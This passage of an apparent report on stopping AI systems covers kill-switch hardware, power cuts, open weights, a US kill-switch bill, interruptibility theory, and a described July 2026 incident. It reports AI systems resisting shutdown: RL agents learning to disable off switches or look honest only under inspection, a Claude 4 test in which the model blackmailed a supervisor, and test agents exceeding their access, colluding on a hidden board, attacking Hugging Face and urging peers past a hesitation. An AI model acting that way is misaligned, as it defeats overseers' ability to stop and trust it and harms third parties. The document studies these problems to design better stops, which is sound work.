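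**Misuse of the switch.** Whoever renews the licences can also refuse them for political or commercial reasons. A government could threaten to shut down another country's data centres, so foreign buyers would have reason to choose chips without the switch. Perez notes that how well the scheme works depends on who decides on renewals and on what evidence. The June order is a warning, since it halted a widely used service and the government published no specific finding to justify it. A licensing authority would need at least published criteria and a quick appeal.

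**Chips already sold.** Nobody can add a circuit to a finished processor, and a firmware update works only if the owner installs it. If the world's total AI computing power doubled every year, old chips remained in use, and every new chip had the switch from today, the share of computing power without the switch would be 1/2ⁿ after n years, which is half after one year and an eighth after three. But those who most want to avoid the switch would buy the old chips, and an eighth of the world's computing power could run many agents.

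The objection about misuse seems the most serious to me-too designs and original ones alike, because better engineering doesn't remove it.

### Cutting the power

Cutting power to the hardware stops an AI system whatever the model computes, but data centres are built to keep running when the grid fails. Batteries normally take over at once and carry the load until generators start. A utility that disconnects the site may therefore not stop the system for hours or days, and only somebody inside can switch off the power that the backup feeds to the servers.

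Even then, Perez notes, the cut stops only what runs at that location. A cut at the provider's data centre leaves the deployer's program running elsewhere, and the provider may be serving the same model from another site. A cut at the deployer's building stops the program and everything else in the building, but the model keeps running.

A sudden power cut can also destroy the logs that investigators need to reconstruct what the agent did. The NCSC recommends protecting logs and making them unalterable where possible. To survive a power cut, they also need to be on another machine with its own power supply. If the operator has a few seconds, it is better to cut the network connections, save the machines' state and then cut the power. Cutting the power first makes sense when the operator no longer trusts the software that would carry out the other steps.

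### Weights that anyone can download

The table of six sites assumes that a provider runs the model. Some developers instead publish the weights, which anyone can then download and run. Whoever runs a copy controls two of the six sites, the model and its servers. The developer can't close that person's account or refuse their requests, and may not know that the copy exists.

Removing the file from the websites that distribute it prevents new downloads from those sites but doesn't affect the copies people already have. Perez notes that none of the instruments he surveyed addresses those sites. California's S.B. 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have gone further than most laws by requiring developers to be able to carry out a "full shutdown". But its definition of that term covered a model's derivatives only if the developer controlled them, so it excluded copies that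 other people controlled.

Charlotte Wilson of the security company Check Point told ITPro that AI runs on phones, laptops and data-centre networks. "You'd have to find all of it before you could shut it down," Wilson said. If 10,000 people have a copy of a model and the authorities find 99% of the copies, 100 remain, and any of those can be duplicated as quickly as any other file.

The largest models are somewhat easier to stop because they need several expensive processors working together, which rules out phones and most laptops. If those processors are rented, the cloud operator can shut down the server. Someone who owns the processors still needs accounts on other services before the agent can do much damage, and the owners of those services can block it. An authority that licenses chips could in theory stop them without the owner's consent, but it would have to know which chips were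 running the dangerous copy or stop many others too.

Only the owner can dependably stop a small model running on a private machine. Jason Rebholz of Evoke Security told IT Brew that a universal kill switch is close to impossible, and he recommends that companies control their own agents and keep other people's out of their systems. This is less than lawmakers want from a kill switch, but it is probably the best defence against freely available copies.

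### The AI Kill Switch Act

US Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) on 23 July 2026. It would require the largest AI companies to maintain the means to stop their systems, and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order them to use those means after a serious incident. Perez lists four measures in the bill. All four act at the provider-side sites among his six.

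| Measure | Where it acts | What it leaves running |
|---|---|---|
| Stop inference | The model | Programs, with the tool calls they have issued |
| Terminate access | The user's connection to the model | The user's program, which may find another model |
| Suspend an identified use pattern | Requests to the model that match the pattern | Requests that don't match it |
| Shut the system down | The company's own system | Customers' programs and copies outside the company's control |

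Perez concludes that no measure covers the servers, the compute hardware or the power supply. This is correct about what the bill names but slightly understates its effect, because a company ordered to stop inference would have to do so on the model's servers. The bill would require no action at the program's server, from other firms that supply tools, or from cloud and power companies. If a company refused to comply, the Secretary could fine it but could not use this bill to order its cloud operator to take the servers offline.

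Cost and revenue thresholds narrow the bill further. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill covers a system only if the computing used to train it cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices. If the operator offers the system to others, the bill applies only if the operator also earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous year. A developer that gives its weights away could easily fall below the revenue threshold, even if its model is among the most capable.

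The bill might not have applied to the attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI disclosed two days before Lieu and Moran introduced the bill. It covers only incidents that occur outside "red-teaming or other structured testing", and only systems that a company offers to third parties. The attack began during an internal test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released. A lawyer could argue that the agents had left the test by the time they reached another company's computers, but the model was still unreleased.

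Companies would have 15 days to report an incident, so the power is of little use against an agent in the middle of causing harm, but it suits a system that remains dangerous after the first incident. Penalties would be up to $2 million a day, or up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. A system at the revenue threshold earns about $1.4 million a day, so either maximum fine would exceed its income. A system that earned $50 billion a year would make about $137 million a day, and its owner could afford to defy the order for some time.

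Some of the details are better thought out. Perez notes that, of the proposals he examined, only this bill requires companies to preserve a model's weights and operating data when they stop it, which is a reason not to simply cut the power. A company would have 48 hours to ask for reconsideration and the department would have five days to answer, but the halt would stay in force in the meantime. However, the bill sets no time limit on an order and no conditions for resuming operation.

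The bills competing with Lieu and Moran's have different targets. The Frontier Act would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if there is an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The Stop Rogue AI Act would have a federal standards agency write guidelines for identifying and controlling agents, which is closer to targeting the program itself than anything in Lieu and Moran's bill.

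On 26 November 2026, the AI Kill Switch Act was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast. Lieu wanted a vote before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. If the bill doesn't pass by then, its supporters will have to reintroduce it in the next Congress, where Democrats will control both chambers and Lieu will hold the party's fourth-ranking House post. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) wrote in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* on 1 December that the form of the new majority's AI policy was still unclear.

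## How the placement of a stop changes what the system learns to do about it

A system that is still learning may carry a lesson from a halt into its next run, and the lesson depends on how the halt appears in the training record. If the stop acts before the program records the action, the halt appears as one of the system's own actions, and some learning methods disregard it. If the stop acts afterwards, the record shows a normal action after which nothing worked. A system using the same methods then treats the halt as a feature of the place where it happened and learns to avoid that place.

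### What safe interruptibility requires

Orseau and Armstrong illustrate the problem with a warehouse robot that can sort boxes indoors or get more reward by carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, someone has to shut the robot down and carry it in. The robot gets no reward for those trips, so it has more reason to stay indoors. Its operators only meant to keep it dry, but its rewards don't reflect that.

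In their model, an interruption changes the probability that the agent takes action a to

θ · I · π_INT(a) + (1 − θ · I) · π(a)

Here π(a) is the probability that the agent's own policy would choose a, and π_INT(a) is the probability under the policy that the designers impose, such as standing still. The number I, between 0 and 1, measures how strongly the situation calls for an interruption, and θ limits how often an interruption takes effect. Suppose the agent's own policy always walks on, the imposed policy always stands still, I is 1 and θ is 0.9. The agent then stands still nine times out of ten.

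An agent is safely interruptible if its own policy still converges on what would be best without interruptions. This means that, as the agent learns, the gap must shrink to zero between the reward it would collect if nobody interrupted it again and the most that any policy could collect, both measured from the situations the interrupted agent actually reaches.

θ is the chance that a press of the button works. The proofs require it to start below 1 and rise slowly towards 1, because an agent that people always stop at the same door never finds out what lies beyond it and so can't learn the best policy. One schedule that satisfies the proofs sets θ to 1 − c/log t after t steps, with c no greater than 1. With c at 1, the agent would still ignore about 7% of presses after a million steps. Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether θ could rise faster without losing the guarantee. For an emergency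 stop, a designer should make every press work and let the agent explore beyond the door some other way, perhaps in a simulator.

### One doorway, two records

Suppose an agent loses 1 point for each step and earns 50 for reaching a goal. The short route takes three steps, so it scores 47 if uninterrupted. On half the runs, an operator halts the agent at a doorway after the first step. The agent loses another point for the halted step and the run ends, for a total of −2. A longer route of five steps passes a button that disables the operator's switch. This route always reaches the goal and scores 45.

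The operator wants the agent to take the short route and accept the halts. Whether it does depends on how it estimates the value of being in the doorway. From there, continuing is worth 48, because the agent is two steps from the goal, and halting is worth −1.

Q-learning, the method in Riedl and Harrison's robot experiment, is off-policy: it can learn the value of one way of acting while the agent behaves in another. It values a situation by the best action available there, whichever action follows. If the record lists "halt" as a separate action, the halts lower only the value of halting. The first step of the short route is then worth

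−1 + max(48, −1) = 47

Sarsa, a closely related method, is on-policy. It learns the value of what the agent really does, interruptions included, by using the action that actually comes next. On half the runs that action is the halt, so the first step is worth

−1 + ½ × 48 + ½ × (−1) = 22.5

If the operator instead locks the wheels after the agent has chosen to walk on and the program has recorded "walk on", the record no longer contains a separate halting action. Walking on from the doorway then appears to succeed half the time and fail half the time. Q-learning has no better action available, so it also arrives at 22.5.

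| Learning method and record | Value of the doorway | Short route | Long route | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, halt recorded as its own action | 48 | 47 | 45 | Takes the short route and leaves the switch alone |
| Sarsa, same record | 23.5 | 22.5 | 45 | Disables the switch |
| Q-learning, halt after "walk on" is in the record | 23.5 | 22.5 | 45 | Disables the switch |

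The first and third rows have the same algorithm, building and operator, and the operator intervenes equally often in both. They differ only in the position of the stop relative to the record.

Halts can also be rare and still teach the wrong lesson. If the operator halts a fraction p of the runs, a learner that accounts for the halts values the short route at 47 − 49p. This falls below 45 once p exceeds about 4%, so halting one run in twenty is enough.

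Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible and ordinary Sarsa is not. They fix Sarsa by changing one term in its update, so that it uses an action drawn from its own policy instead of the one the interruption imposed. In the doorway example, the modified version would use "walk on" and get 47.

An engineer can apply this to the stops in earlier sections by checking what ends up in the training data. An override in a robot's control software can replace a command before the program records it. A brake on the wheels or a power cut acts after the command is recorded. A tool gateway can do either, because the program can log a blocked call as its own kind of step or as an ordinary call that returned an error, a choice few designers would think of as a safety decision.

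Orseau and Armstrong warn that deleting the interrupted runs from the training data, though seemingly simpler, is likely to introduce its own bias. Suppose the operator halts the agent only when a worker is standing behind a door. The remaining runs would all show a clear doorway, and the agent would learn that it can walk through safely.

The same bias can affect the Q-learning agent that leaves the switch alone if that agent can't see the worker. In Orseau and Armstrong's model, the decision to interrupt depends only on the agent's own history of actions and observations, but a human operator often interrupts because of something the agent can't sense. An agent that has learned to ignore such interruptions will go through the door at full speed when the operator is absent. Someone therefore has to keep operating the stop after training ends.

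### Tests of the same effect

The off-switch test in *AI Safety Gridworlds* closely resembles the doorway example. An agent has to pass a square where, half the time, an interruption holds it until the run ends. It keeps losing a point per step while it waits, so an interruption lowers its score more than in the doorway example. A button on a longer path disables the interruption. The researchers trained two agents, A2C and Rainbow, 20 times each for a million steps and discarded the worst quarter of the runs. A2C, an on-policy method, learned to press the button, but Rainbow, which builds on Q-learning, did not.

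Rainbow's result depended on a small change to the code. The original version would have recorded the move the agent proposed, even when an interruption replaced it. The program had to update on the move that took place instead. The first and third rows of the table differ in the same way.

*AI Safety Gridworlds* attributes the contrast to the difference between off-policy and on-policy learning. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, showed that this is not the deciding factor. They extended the usual mathematical model of reinforcement learning with a function that gives the probability of each action being carried out, given the agent's policy and the situation. The function can represent an operator's override, a safety filter or a damaged motor. They then asked which objective each learning method ends up satisfying when the executed action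 can differ from the chosen one.

They tested four methods. Two are versions of Sarsa. "Virtual" Sarsa looks ahead using the action its own policy would choose, as in Orseau and Armstrong's repair, while "empirical" Sarsa uses the action that took place. Another method, an evolution strategy, tries out many policies and keeps those that earn the most reward.

| Method | How it values what comes next | Disables the off switch? | Drinks the whisky? |
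|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Best available action | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa (on-policy) | Action its own policy would choose | No | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa (on-policy) | Action that took place | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategy | Total reward of complete runs | Yes | No |

The whisky test shows the drawback of ignoring interruptions. A bottle on the agent's path gives a small reward, but once the agent takes it, random moves replace most of its own and it struggles to reach the goal. A method that ignores changes to the agent's actions also ignores this harm. No method in the table passes both tests.

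A designer can handle both kinds of interference correctly by recording them differently. If the program logs the move that the drunken agent intended, Q-learning treats the stumbling as a fact about the world and avoids the bottle. If it logs an operator's halt as an action, Q-learning ignores the halt. Langlois and Everitt note that this works only when the interference depends on the agent's choice in the current situation, so it doesn't work for a supervisor who inspects the agent's whole policy before deciding whether to interfere.

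They tested that kind of supervisor as well. In both simulation and reality, the agent could complete a task honestly or exploit a flaw in the reward. In reality, honest work earned 2 points and exploitation earned 3. Before each real task, the supervisor ran the agent's policy in the simulation. If it saw exploitation there, it aborted the real task, with a penalty of 3 points.

- Q-learning and virtual Sarsa kept trying to exploit the real task, and the supervisor kept aborting it.
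- Empirical Sarsa retreated to the simulation, which nobody supervised, and exploited the flaw there for 1 point.
- The evolution strategy behaved well in the simulation and exploited the flaw in reality, which earned the most.

All 100 training runs of each method ended this way. Langlois and Everitt prefer the first result, although it earns the least reward, because the failure is easy to see. The evolution strategy's result is the most worrying, since the supervisor's check passed even though the fault remained. The strategy kept the policies that scored highest, and these were policies that looked honest under inspection, although nothing in the method refers to deception.

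A stop based on a learned filter has a similar weakness. Langlois and Everitt cite earlier work by Saunders and colleagues in which an agent trained behind such a filter learned to defeat it. A stop used during training should therefore not be the only one used afterwards.

It is uncertain how much of this carries over to language-model agents. Developers mostly train them with policy-gradient methods, which directly raise the probability of behaviour that scores well. Orseau and Armstrong left open whether methods that search over policies can easily be made safely interruptible. *AI Safety Gridworlds* lists policy-gradient methods among those that are not safely interruptible, though a simple change sometimes helps. If a developer scores a halted run as a failure, training will discourage whatever came before the halt. The score alone doesn't distinguish the mistake that made the user step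 in from the progress report that let the user notice it.

### When the system can foresee the stop

All these results concern what a system learns from past interruptions, but a system that plans doesn't need those lessons. Given a map of the building and the operator's habits, it could calculate 22.5 and 45 before taking a step. This is Yudkowsky's objection to the 2016 method, and the argument behind it has five premises.

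1. The system chooses actions by predicting their consequences and comparing them with a goal.
2. It can foresee that someone may stop it.
3. A stop would leave the goal less fully achieved.
4. Some action open to it makes a stop less likely, at a cost smaller than the loss it expects to avoid.
5. Nothing else that the system values outweighs the gain from that action.

If all five premises hold, the system will act to avoid the stop. The fourth premise can be written as d × L > c, where d is the reduction in the probability of a stop, L is the loss to the goal from a stop, and c is the loss from the avoiding action. In the doorway example, d is 0.5, L is 49 and c is 2, so the agent gives up 2 points for an expected gain of 24.5.

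*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) quotes Stuart Russell's summary of the argument, that "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Russell concludes that more or less any definite objective gives a machine reason to preserve itself. The argument doesn't assume that the machine has a survival instinct.

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, argues that a reason to resist shutdown for the sake of one goal may not hold once all of an agent's goals are considered. Staying switched on may help an agent fetch coffee, but the agent may also care about what people want, and resisting them would work against that goal. Whether it resists depends on what its goals are and how it weighs them, which the general argument that agents will resist shutdown doesn't specify. Thorstad is mainly concerned with existential catastrophe, for which the argument would have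 to show that agents resist a stop even when their actions are about to cause a catastrophe that would badly set back most goals.

This is a fair criticism of the argument as a proof of extreme danger, but it matters less when deciding where to put a stop. An agent that is deleting the wrong emails may give a lot of weight to its owner's wishes and still be mistaken about them. By its estimate, the deletions match those wishes, so the fifth premise holds exactly when the owner needs the stop.

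Placement mainly affects the fourth premise. If no action the agent can take affects the stop, d is zero and the agent gains nothing by resisting, whatever it values. A bank that can freeze the agent's account puts the stop out of the agent's reach, provided the agent can't persuade the bank's staff or open another account. Riedl and Harrison's simulated world addresses the third premise by letting the reward continue. Keeping the switch secret would address the second, but that fails once the agent reads about the switch. The remaining proposals change what the agent wants.

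### A robot that is unsure what people want

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) models a robot that aims to do what is good for a human but is uncertain what that is. The robot is considering an action worth U to the human, who knows U. It can act at once and bypass the human, switch itself off for a value of 0, or announce the action and wait for the human to either let it proceed or switch the robot off.

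A human who always judges correctly lets the robot proceed only when U is positive. Waiting is therefore worth the average of U with every negative value replaced by 0, and

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

where E stands for the average over the robot's beliefs. The left side is the value of waiting, and the right side is the better of acting at once and switching off. Suppose the robot thinks U is 10 with probability 60% and −10 with probability 40%. Acting at once is worth 2 on average and waiting is worth 6, because the human filters out the bad cases. The robot gains from having an off switch whenever it thinks both good and bad outcomes are possible.

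The result weakens when the human makes mistakes. In the same example, let the robot be confident to degree p (at least one half) that the action is good, and let the human decide wrongly with probability e either way. Waiting is then worth 10(p − e) and acting at once 10(2p − 1), so the robot waits only if

e < 1 − p

The robot defers only while the human is less likely to be wrong than the robot is. A robot that is 60% sure defers if the human is wrong less than 40% of the time, but one that is 99% sure defers only if the human is wrong less than 1% of the time.

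Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that it can be good for a robot to defer less to people who make mistakes. A self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, for example, shouldn't give the child an off switch. But the robot compares the human's error rate with its estimate of its own, so a robot that is confident but wrong about what people want will bypass them when they most need the switch. This is the main objection to relying on the robot's uncertainty, and the problem gets worse as the robot learns and becomes more confident.

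Later work on the off-switch game has mostly added conditions. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) points to a narrow balance, since a robot that is too uncertain defers so often that it is of little use. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) finds that when the human has limited rationality, the robot leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) lets the human and the robot each know things the other doesn't, and finds that giving either one more information can make the robot defer more or less. So an operator can't assume that better reports from an agent, or better data for it, will make the agent easier to stop.

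### Why indifference is hard to build

A stricter approach requires the agent to try neither to prevent nor to cause a press of the shutdown button. The philosopher Elliott Thornley combines this with two other requirements, that the agent shut down when someone presses the button and that it otherwise pursue its goals competently. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) adopts much the same three requirements and models them as a game between a human and a robot in which every act includes a shutdown setting.

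Thornley's first theorem makes the difficulty precise. As Thorstad sets it out, it rests on six assumptions about the agent.

1. Its preference between two options doesn't depend on what else is on offer.
2. Its preferences are transitive: if it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
3. It likes a higher chance of a better prospect.
4. Shifting probability between prospects that it finds equally good makes no difference to it.
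5. It plans backwards, predicting what it would choose later and choosing now in that light.
6. It doesn't care whether it has interfered with the button, only about what results.

Under these assumptions, an agent will reliably act to prevent a button press if it prefers what it expects with the button unpressed, and will reliably press the button itself if it prefers what it expects after a press. The theorem implies one of these behaviors unless the agent is exactly indifferent between the two outcomes.

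Stuart Armstrong once proposed compensating an agent for being interrupted, but the amount has to be set carefully. In the doorway example, a halted run totals −2 points and a completed run totals 47, so a compensating reward of 49 makes the agent indifferent. With a reward of 46, the agent still loses 3 points when it is halted, but this happens on only half the runs, so the loss is too small to justify the two extra steps of the long route. With a reward of 55, the agent would prefer to be halted and might try to cause the interruption. A designer would have to calculate the reward for every situation, using the agent's own estimate of what it would gain by continuing.

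Thorstad accepts the first five assumptions for the sake of argument and observes that some natural replies reject the sixth. His example is a dog that picks up something unpleasant on a walk and drops it when told to. The dog would rather eat the thing, but its preference changes when it hears the order. An agent could similarly prefer to continue but prefer to stop if asked.

The example makes obedience after an order seem ordinary, but it is less convincing on the second of Thornley's requirements. Many dogs that know they will have to drop a find run out of earshot instead. An agent with such preferences would also need an aversion to avoiding the order, which amounts to giving up the sixth assumption. Developers can try to instil that aversion through training, as Anthropic does when it asks Claude in its constitution not to undermine oversight, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that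 the training will succeed.

### An agent that wants to be switched off

Conitzer drops the requirement that the agent should not seek shutdown and makes shutdown the agent's main goal. Useful work is a secondary goal, which the agent pursues while it can't reach the switch. As a safety measure, this design is meant to make the system shut itself down once its abilities pass a certain level.

The design places a deliberately weak enclosure inside one that is as strong as possible. The agent works in the inner enclosure, and a simple shutdown button lies just outside it. Any ability that would worry the designers should be enough for the agent to reach the button. If they fear unrestricted web access, for instance, they can set up a website that shuts the agent down on its first visit, and tell the agent about it. An agent that gains web access then has an immediate, harmless use for it.

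Conitzer gives an informal proof that a dangerous system never gets built, given four assumptions:

1. For every dangerous set of abilities, some strictly weaker set is enough to reach the button.
2. Developers will build and fully test a system between those two levels before they build a dangerous one.
3. That system will in fact go straight to the button and press it.
4. Developers will then stop building stronger systems.

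If a dangerous system existed, developers would have tested a weaker one first, it would have shut itself down, and they would have stopped there, so the dangerous system would never have been built. The proof is easy because the assumptions already contain nearly all of the conclusion, as Conitzer admits. The first assumption requires designers to foresee every dangerous ability. The fourth may be the least realistic, because a company whose product keeps switching itself off has a strong reason to make the button harder to reach.

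An agent whose goal is to be shut down might cause damage in reaching that goal, or create other systems to make sure it stays off. Today's language models don't simply pursue the goal in their instructions, and one trained to complete every task might finish the secondary work before shutting down. Conitzer also worries that people may rely on an agent for years before it works out how to reach the shutdown button.

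For an operator, the larger limitation is that the valve responds to ability and not to misconduct. An agent of ordinary ability that deletes the wrong inbox would never reach the button, so the operator still needs a separate stop. The valve could be a useful addition where a developer fears a sudden jump in ability, since it doesn't depend on anyone noticing the jump in time.

### Resistance in tests

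Learning agents can come to avoid an ending without having survival as a goal. Conitzer cites a study of agents that earned reward for encountering unfamiliar things in video games. Their designers attached no penalty to death, which only sent the agents back to the start, but the agents learned to avoid dying because the start had become too familiar.

Language models have also resisted a shutdown that they could foresee. Thorstad describes a test that Anthropic reported when it released Claude 4 in 2025. The model could infer from fictional emails that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 p.m., and it blackmailed the supervisor to have the shutdown cancelled. The emails supplied both the motive and the compromising information, so the test shows that resistance can occur under those conditions, but not how common it is in ordinary work.

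Thorstad grants that some current systems resist shutdown in some situations, and that some future ones probably will too unless developers intervene substantially. He rejects the inference that systems will resist shutdown even when their actions would lead to an existential catastrophe, because the existing tests are too limited to support it. That seems right, though the weaker claim alone gives a deployer reason to act. Perez judges that engineers have made real progress on resistance but do not yet have a robust solution.

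Thorstad argues that the technical methods for making agents accept shutdown impose a high "safety tax", meaning a loss of performance, and that developers should know how much agents resist shutdown before accepting that loss. Moving a stop out of the agent's reach requires separate machines, accounts and staff, but it does not reduce the model's abilities. The stop also keeps working if the next model has different dispositions, so moving it is the better first investment.

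<!-- Note to the editor, not part of the section: the Schlatter study (2509.14260) is left out. The researcher's note on Thorstad says that paper was marked not to be used and that you should be asked first. May it be used? The 15.8% figure (2601.17344) is also left out, because no page for it was supplied. -->

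## Stopping many agents at once

Even if an agent cannot tamper with its stop mechanism, that mechanism halts only that agent. When several agents share a job, the others can continue it after one is stopped.

Suppose the expense agent divides its 200 receipts among ten sub-agents. If the employer stops the first agent, the sub-agents keep submitting claims. If the employer stops one sub-agent, the first agent notices the missing result and may start a replacement. If the agents share a list of unsubmitted receipts, any agent that later opens the list can continue from the last entry, even an agent started for another purpose.

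### The attack on Hugging Face

Much of this happened in July 2026, while OpenAI was testing its models on difficult hacking tasks with reduced safeguards. Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, examined the records. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

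The agents also delegated work. One coordinator sent roughly a tenth of all assignments during its active periods, and the recipients often passed parts on to others. Of 30 agents the investigators picked at random, 9 had at some point received work that originated with this coordinator. It arrived about ten hours after the board was founded and received the founder's accumulated notes, so stopping the founder after that would have achieved little.

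Some agents ran experiments that would probably ruin their own tasks, because the results would help the others. Stopping agents one by one does little damage to a group like this.

OpenAI had several chances to intervene before the attack:

- **Late May.** According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal team saw an agent using a message board and noticed unauthorised internet access.
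- **27 June.** A monitoring tool raised an alert. On-call staff decided that the test did not need to be stopped, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) recounts.
- **5 July.** Heavy agent traffic had crashed the internal software store that held the board. Security staff opened an incident and later rebuilt the store, which happened to erase the board. Testing then resumed.
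- **8 July.** Agents in the new tests had a board again. The attack on Hugging Face's servers began in earnest three days later.

The people leading the July response did not know about the board or understand its importance. OpenAI also had software that monitors a model's written reasoning, but did not run it on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the software's current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach.

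OpenAI now expects staff who receive an alert of the highest severity to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This is a sensible default, but 30 minutes is a long time to leave a large group of agents running. At the earlier assumed rate of 20 tool calls a minute per agent, 1,200 agents would make 720,000 calls in 30 minutes. OpenAI says it eventually wants fully automatic shutdown for severe cases.

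### The channel between agents

An operator can interrupt a group of agents by closing the channel they use to communicate, an option that doesn't exist for a single agent. A group of 1,200 agents has 719,400 possible pairs, but if all the agents communicate through one shared store, closing it cuts every connection at once. The operator doesn't have to know which agents are involved.

An interruption can be temporary. The July rebuild erased the agents' messages, but later agents could still find another way to communicate. Agents also had more than one channel. Wijk and colleagues report OpenAI's estimate that the main board carried at least 95% of the unauthorised communication through the store, but they also found that some agents exchanged files through outside services.

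Material in a store also outlasts the agents that put it there. On 19 July, agents built on a different model and running in a separate test found access material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator rights, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. Stopping the earlier agents would not have prevented this. An operator has to copy the store for investigators, empty it, and replace any key that was in it.

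Closing the channel doesn't stop the agents, since each one can continue with what it already knows. It can also prevent agents from objecting to each other's actions. In one exchange, an agent asked the others for consent before emailing the owner of a dataset, and another agent refused. That refusal would not have arrived over a closed channel. But objections were a weak safeguard, because more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack quickly joined in. It would be safer to block the agents' outgoing actions before closing the channel.

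### Stopping at the target

Agents can also be interrupted at the systems they act on. Hugging Face says in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it detected and analysed an intrusion by AI agents largely with its own AI. According to eSecurity Planet's *Hugging Face Discloses Autonomous AI Agent Attack*, the company closed the routes the agents had used, removed the agents, rebuilt the affected systems and replaced the compromised credentials.

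Replacing a credential that agents rely on stops 700 of them as easily as one, and it depends very little on the agents themselves.

It is hard to tell how much Hugging Face contributed to the halt, because activity against it fell sharply for two other reasons. By the morning of 12 July, many of the agents' runs had ended, including those of all the central coordinators that Wijk and colleagues identified. The agents had also failed to find what they were looking for in the attack, mainly clues about how the test's automatic scorer worked.

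Hugging Face could protect only its own systems. From 13 to 19 July, agents turned back to OpenAI's internal network and gained full control of a research cluster. Hugging Face also stopped the agents on its systems only after they had obtained some private data.

Finding the source took longer because each company had only part of the evidence. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI contacted it the next day, as a customer worried about its own data. On 20 July, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials in an outside account that the agents had used for storage. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials, and its investigation had found the same account and the name of an OpenAI server. If the companies had compared such details on 17 July, they might have found the source three days sooner.

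OpenAI then had to stop the activity piece by piece. In the first hours of 20 July, responders ended six workloads that the agents had created, disabled 311 repositories used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts. They also blocked the test from running. By 23 July, staff reported that every workload using that family of models had stopped. But on 29 July they found another saved version of the model, still in light use, and shut it down too.

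### Agents that act on one another's stops

The agents told one another to stop with words such as HOLD, VETO and STOP to avoid disrupting each other's work, and they sometimes obeyed. When one agent asked the group to hold while it prepared the next step against Hugging Face, others waited for its permission to continue. Another time, an agent complained that others had ignored its requests to pause.

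These signals could also undo a pause. One agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems because its instructions did not cover real outside targets. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent took this as authorisation and went ahead. OpenAI is now training its models to distrust such instructions. As with stop orders, the program should verify who is releasing a pause, so that another agent's message can't end it.

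An agent could also interfere when a person orders another agent to stop. The blackmail test described earlier concerned a model's own shutdown, so it is weak evidence about how agents respond to the shutdown of others. But Wijk and colleagues found that the agents in July were generally inclined to help their peers, even with activity they recognised as unethical. That is a good reason not to let one agent carry out another's shutdown or access the shutdown controls.

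### What the other agents learn

Interrupting one learning agent can change the behaviour of others that nobody has interrupted. El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues (2017), in *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate this with two self-driving cars on a narrow road. Both cars earn reward for speed and lose some for driving too close to the car in front. Adam, in the front car, often takes over and brakes, but not when Bob's car is close behind, because he fears a collision.

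Bob's car therefore learns to follow too closely. It loses a little reward for the short distance but gains more because Adam no longer slows it down. Adam's brake still works, but he is afraid to use it when the road is covered in snow and he needs it. Making Bob's car ignore its own interruptions would not help, because it never had any. A malicious Adam could deliberately use his brake to teach the car behind a dangerous habit.

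The proof in the paper uses a simpler game. Two agents, A and B, each choose 0 or 1, and both earn 1 point if their choices match. Suppose B chooses 0 in 90% of rounds when left alone. If A records only its own choices, it learns that 0 is worth 0.9 points on average and 1 is worth 0.1. If an operator then interrupts B in half the rounds and makes it choose 1, B's share of zeros falls to 45%. A's estimates become 0.45 and 0.55, so A switches to 1. Q-learning keeps A's own interruptions from distorting what it learns, but A can't distinguish B's interruptions from a change in the environment.

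One fix is to let A record both agents' choices. A match on 0 is then worth 1 point however often the operator interrupts B. El Mhamdi and colleagues prove that this works if the agents explore enough and their learning rule doesn't depend on the interruptions. But with ten agents and five possible actions each, a learner has to record nearly 9.8 million values for every situation instead of five.

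In the other repair, every agent receives a signal after each step showing whether any agent was interrupted, and if one was, they all leave that step out of their training data. B again chooses 0 in 90% of the remaining rounds, and A's estimates return to 0.9 and 0.1.

This is compatible with Orseau and Armstrong's warning against deleting interrupted runs, because the two cases differ in what prompts the interruption. In El Mhamdi and colleagues' model, the chance of an interruption may depend on the situation and the actions, but not on the result that follows, so the deleted steps would have led to the same mix of results as the ones that remain. Deleting runs does change the mix when an operator steps in only because a worker is behind the door.

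Discarding experience also becomes expensive in a large group. If an operator interrupts each of m agents independently in a fraction p of steps, the share of steps left for training is

(1 − p)ᵐ

If p is 1%, ten agents would keep 90% of their experience, a hundred would keep 37%, and 1,200 would keep about six steps in a million.

The proofs cover agents that store values in a table and don't communicate, so they don't apply directly to groups of language models. But if a developer rewards a coordinating agent for finished jobs and people sometimes stop its sub-agents, the coordinator could learn a similar lesson and start spare ones.

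### When deference does not add up

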